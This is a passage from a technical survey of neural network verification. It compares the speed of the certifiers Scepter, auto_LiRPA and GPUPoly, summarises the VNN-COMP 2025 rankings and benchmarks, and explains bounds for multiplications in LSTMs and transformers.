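The original DeepPoly program took 322 seconds per image on ConvBig for CIFAR-10, about 20,000 times as long as Scepter, which uses the same rules. The comparison is only a rough one because the 2019 DeepPoly test used a larger epsilon and no graphics processor.

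On the networks that both completed, Scepter was on average 5.69 times as fast as auto_LiRPA. This figure mostly reflects small networks. Scepter averaged 8.48 times as fast on networks with fewer than 10,000 neurons, where auto_LiRPA already needs only milliseconds, and 1.95 times as fast on those with 100,000 to a million. Switching from auto_LiRPA to Scepter would therefore save about half the time on a single proof for a large network.

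Some of the failures may be due to the test's limits on time or memory. GPUPoly took 11 times as long as Scepter on ResNet34. At the same ratio, it would need about 35 minutes on ResNet50, so it might finish with more time. It did complete ResNet50 with BoxPoly, in 664 seconds. On ResNet34, auto_LiRPA more likely ran out of memory than time, because at its usual ratio to Scepter it would have needed only about 90 seconds.

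The analyses of ResNet50 and VGG-16 are evidence that the method scales to large networks, but not that it can prove useful robustness for them. Singh and colleagues write that Scepter "certifies both", but they report running times for these networks and not the share of images proved robust. The regions are also very small. An epsilon of 0.00004 on ResNet50 is about a hundredth of one brightness step in a stored image, and 0.000075 on VGG-16 is about a fiftieth. No other stored image lies in such a region, so for ordinary image files, running the network once would be enough to check the property.

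The speed did lead to more proofs on small networks, where a certifier can split the input region into many boxes. One test used 80 Lyapunov stability properties of a neural controller for a quadrotor drone. Lyapunov stability means that an energy-like quantity keeps decreasing until the drone reaches its target state. With a limit of 25 seconds per property, the same splitting procedure proved all 80 using Scepter and 12 using auto_LiRPA. Scepter processed a median of 6.3 million boxes per second. The difference was small on a second set of 36 control problems, where 33 were solved using Scepter and 32 using auto_LiRPA.

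### Which tools solve the most problems

Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) compare whole tools rather than single analyses in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*. Each problem in this annual competition consists of a network, a property and a time limit. Teams choose between rented machines of equal cost. Tools get 10 points for a correct proof or counterexample and lose 150 for a wrong answer. The organizers then rescale the points so that the best tool on each of the 16 main benchmarks gets 100.

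| Tool | Main technique | Score | Properties reported true | Counterexamples | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | Linear bounds, branch and bound | 1,566.9 | 1,493 | 1,082 | 0 |
| NeuralSAT | Clause learning with an abstraction of the network | 1,430.2 | 1,382 | 1,055 | 5 |
| PyRAT | Zonotopes, branch and bound | 1,228.4 | 1,074 | 1,018 | 0 |
| CORA | Zonotopes, splitting | 987.2 | 926 | 946 | 2 |
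| NNV | Star sets | 796.4 | 747 | 354 | 0 |
| nnenum | Star sets, zonotopes | 740.3 | 810 | 786 | 0 |
| SobolBox | Sampling | 593.3 | 1,122 | 317 | 55 |

α,β-CROWN combines the methods of α-CROWN and β-CROWN and uses auto_LiRPA for its bounds. NeuralSAT borrows clause learning from logic solvers. When it finds that a combination of active and inactive ReLUs is impossible, it remembers the reason and avoids similar combinations later. Star sets resemble zonotopes, but their symbols can also have to satisfy linear constraints. Kaulen and colleagues conclude that the best tools are converging on linear bound propagation with branch and bound on graphics processors.

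The last row shows a weakness of the scoring. SobolBox tests many sample points and reports a property as true if it finds no violation, a method its developer describes as unsound. The organizers do not know the right answer to most problems in advance, so they count such a report as correct unless another tool produces a counterexample. SobolBox therefore has the third-highest number of properties reported true, although it proved none of them.

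Because of rounding, some counterexamples violated a property on one machine but not on another, so Kaulen and colleagues also calculated scores with a tolerance of 0.000001. With this tolerance, SobolBox had 437 wrong answers, CORA 20, NNV 19, NeuralSAT 17 and PyRAT 2, while α,β-CROWN and nnenum still had none. A wrong answer here isn't necessarily an unsound proof, because the tolerance also accepts inputs that narrowly satisfy the property as counterexamples.

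The totals don't indicate what share of properties a tool would prove on a typical network. The CIFAR-100 benchmark, for example, leaves out images that plain CROWN can verify. The α,β-CROWN team also proposed or helped to propose 4 of the 16 main benchmarks, worth up to 400 points, which could account for the tool's 137-point lead over NeuralSAT. With the tolerance, however, α,β-CROWN scored the maximum of 1,600 points, so no tool did better on any main benchmark, including those that other teams proposed. VNN-COMP's *7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition* (2026) was due to take place in Lisbon in July 2026, so the ranking may have changed.

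On this evidence, α,β-CROWN is the best tool to try first. It needs a licence for the commercial solver Gurobi on some problems, while CORA and NNV require MATLAB. PyRAT's code is not open, but its team states that its analysis is sound in floating-point arithmetic, which may matter more to some users than the number of proofs.

### Size, inputs and an aerospace example

The number of parameters is a poor guide to how hard a network is to certify. These are some of the competition's benchmarks:

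| Benchmark | Task | Parameters | Inputs that can vary |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | Aircraft collision avoidance | 13,000 | 5 |
| Collins RUL | Remaining life of aircraft parts | 60,000–262,000 | 400–800 |
| CIFAR-100 | Image classification | 2.5–3.8 million | 3,072 |
| TinyImageNet | Image classification | 3.6 million | 9,408 |
| cGAN | Image generation | 0.5–68 million | 5 |
| VGG-16 | Image classification | 138 million | up to 150,528 |
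| ViT | Image classification with transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 3,072 |

The cGAN networks are large, but only five input numbers vary, so a certifier can split the input region into small boxes. Some of the VGG-16 properties allow only one pixel to change, which makes them far easier than the Scepter test. Another benchmark, Relusplitter, rewrites networks to compute the same function with more unstable neurons, which makes the same properties harder to prove.

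Collins Aerospace proposed the benchmark on aircraft parts to give researchers a realistic case from aviation, where a manufacturer has to convince the authorities that a system is safe. The benchmark's three convolutional networks take sensor measurements from several successive moments and estimate how much longer a part, such as a bearing or an engine, will last. An airline could use the estimate to replace parts as needed instead of on a fixed schedule.

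The benchmark has three kinds of property. For robustness, between 2 and 16 of the inputs change by 5% to 40%, and the estimate must stay within given limits. For monotonicity, an input shifts by 5% to 20%, and the estimate must move in the expected direction. The third kind requires the estimate to lie in a given range whenever the inputs lie in given ranges. It is closest to what an engineer would write in a specification, because it doesn't refer to any particular test measurement. None of the three establishes that the estimate is accurate, and the first two apply only near the chosen measurements.

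### Recurrent networks and transformers

An affine layer multiplies each neuron by a fixed weight. LSTMs and transformers also multiply neurons by one another, and the product of two variables is not a linear function of the two. The linear bounds used for products when the weights can vary also apply here.

In an LSTM, a gate x between 0 and 1 determines how much of a stored value y the network keeps, and the result is x·y. If y lies in [−1, 1], each of these bounds is sound:

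x·y ≥ −x and x·y ≥ x + y − 1

x·y ≤ x and x·y ≤ 1 − x + y.

A certifier that keeps one lower and one upper bound must choose among the possible bounds, as DeepPoly does for a ReLU. The lower bound x·y ≥ −x is exact when the gate is closed (x = 0), but when x and y are both 1, the product is 1 and the bound is −1. The largest error of such a bound is the product of the widths of the two ranges, here 1 for x and 2 for y. Halving both ranges cuts this error to a quarter, so tight bounds on earlier neurons matter even more than they do for ReLUs.

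An LSTM applies the same step to each word or measurement in a sequence. For a sequence of 50 words, a certifier can treat the LSTM as a network with 50 copies of this step, but errors in bounding one multiplication widen the ranges that enter the next. This may partly explain why linear bounds proved nothing on the normally trained LSTM that Xu and colleagues tested.

The attention layers of a transformer multiply input-dependent values in two steps. The first step scores each word or image patch against every other by multiplying two computed vectors entry by entry and adding up the results. Softmax then turns these scores into positive weights that add up to 1, and the second step uses the weights to average a third set of vectors. Softmax also needs its own bounds because it uses exponentials and a division.

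The competition's ViT benchmark consists of two small CIFAR-10 image classifiers, with two and three layers and three attention heads per layer. The α,β-CROWN team designed them with batch normalization instead of the usual layer normalization. In a trained network, batch normalization is an affine step, while layer normalization divides by a quantity that depends on the input. The two networks classify 59.78% and 62.21% of unaltered images correctly. The properties allow each pixel to change by one brightness step, and the time limit is 100 seconds per image.

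### The distance to language models

These transformers have fewer than 80,000 parameters. GPT-3, a language model from 2020, has 175 billion, more than two million times as many. The number of products is also an obstacle. An attention head that processes 1,000 words with vectors of length 64 needs 64 million products for the scores alone, and a large model has thousands of heads.

Useful properties are also harder to state for language models. Small changes in pixel values describe a set of similar images fairly well, but nobody has an equally simple description of all sentences with the same meaning. The safeNLP benchmark shows one way around both problems. It uses a filter that recognizes certain messages to a chatbot, such as questions about whether the chatbot is human. A language model converts each message into a vector, and a small network with 128 hidden neurons classifies the message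 using 30 numbers from that vector. The certifier analyses only the small network.

The benchmark's designers define an input region by generating variants of a message, changing letters, words or the whole sentence. They convert the variants into vectors and take the smallest box that contains them all. A proof then guarantees that the filter recognizes every vector in the box, including many that no sentence produces. But a new paraphrase can have a vector outside the box, where the proof doesn't apply. The proof also doesn't cover the language model that produces the vectors.
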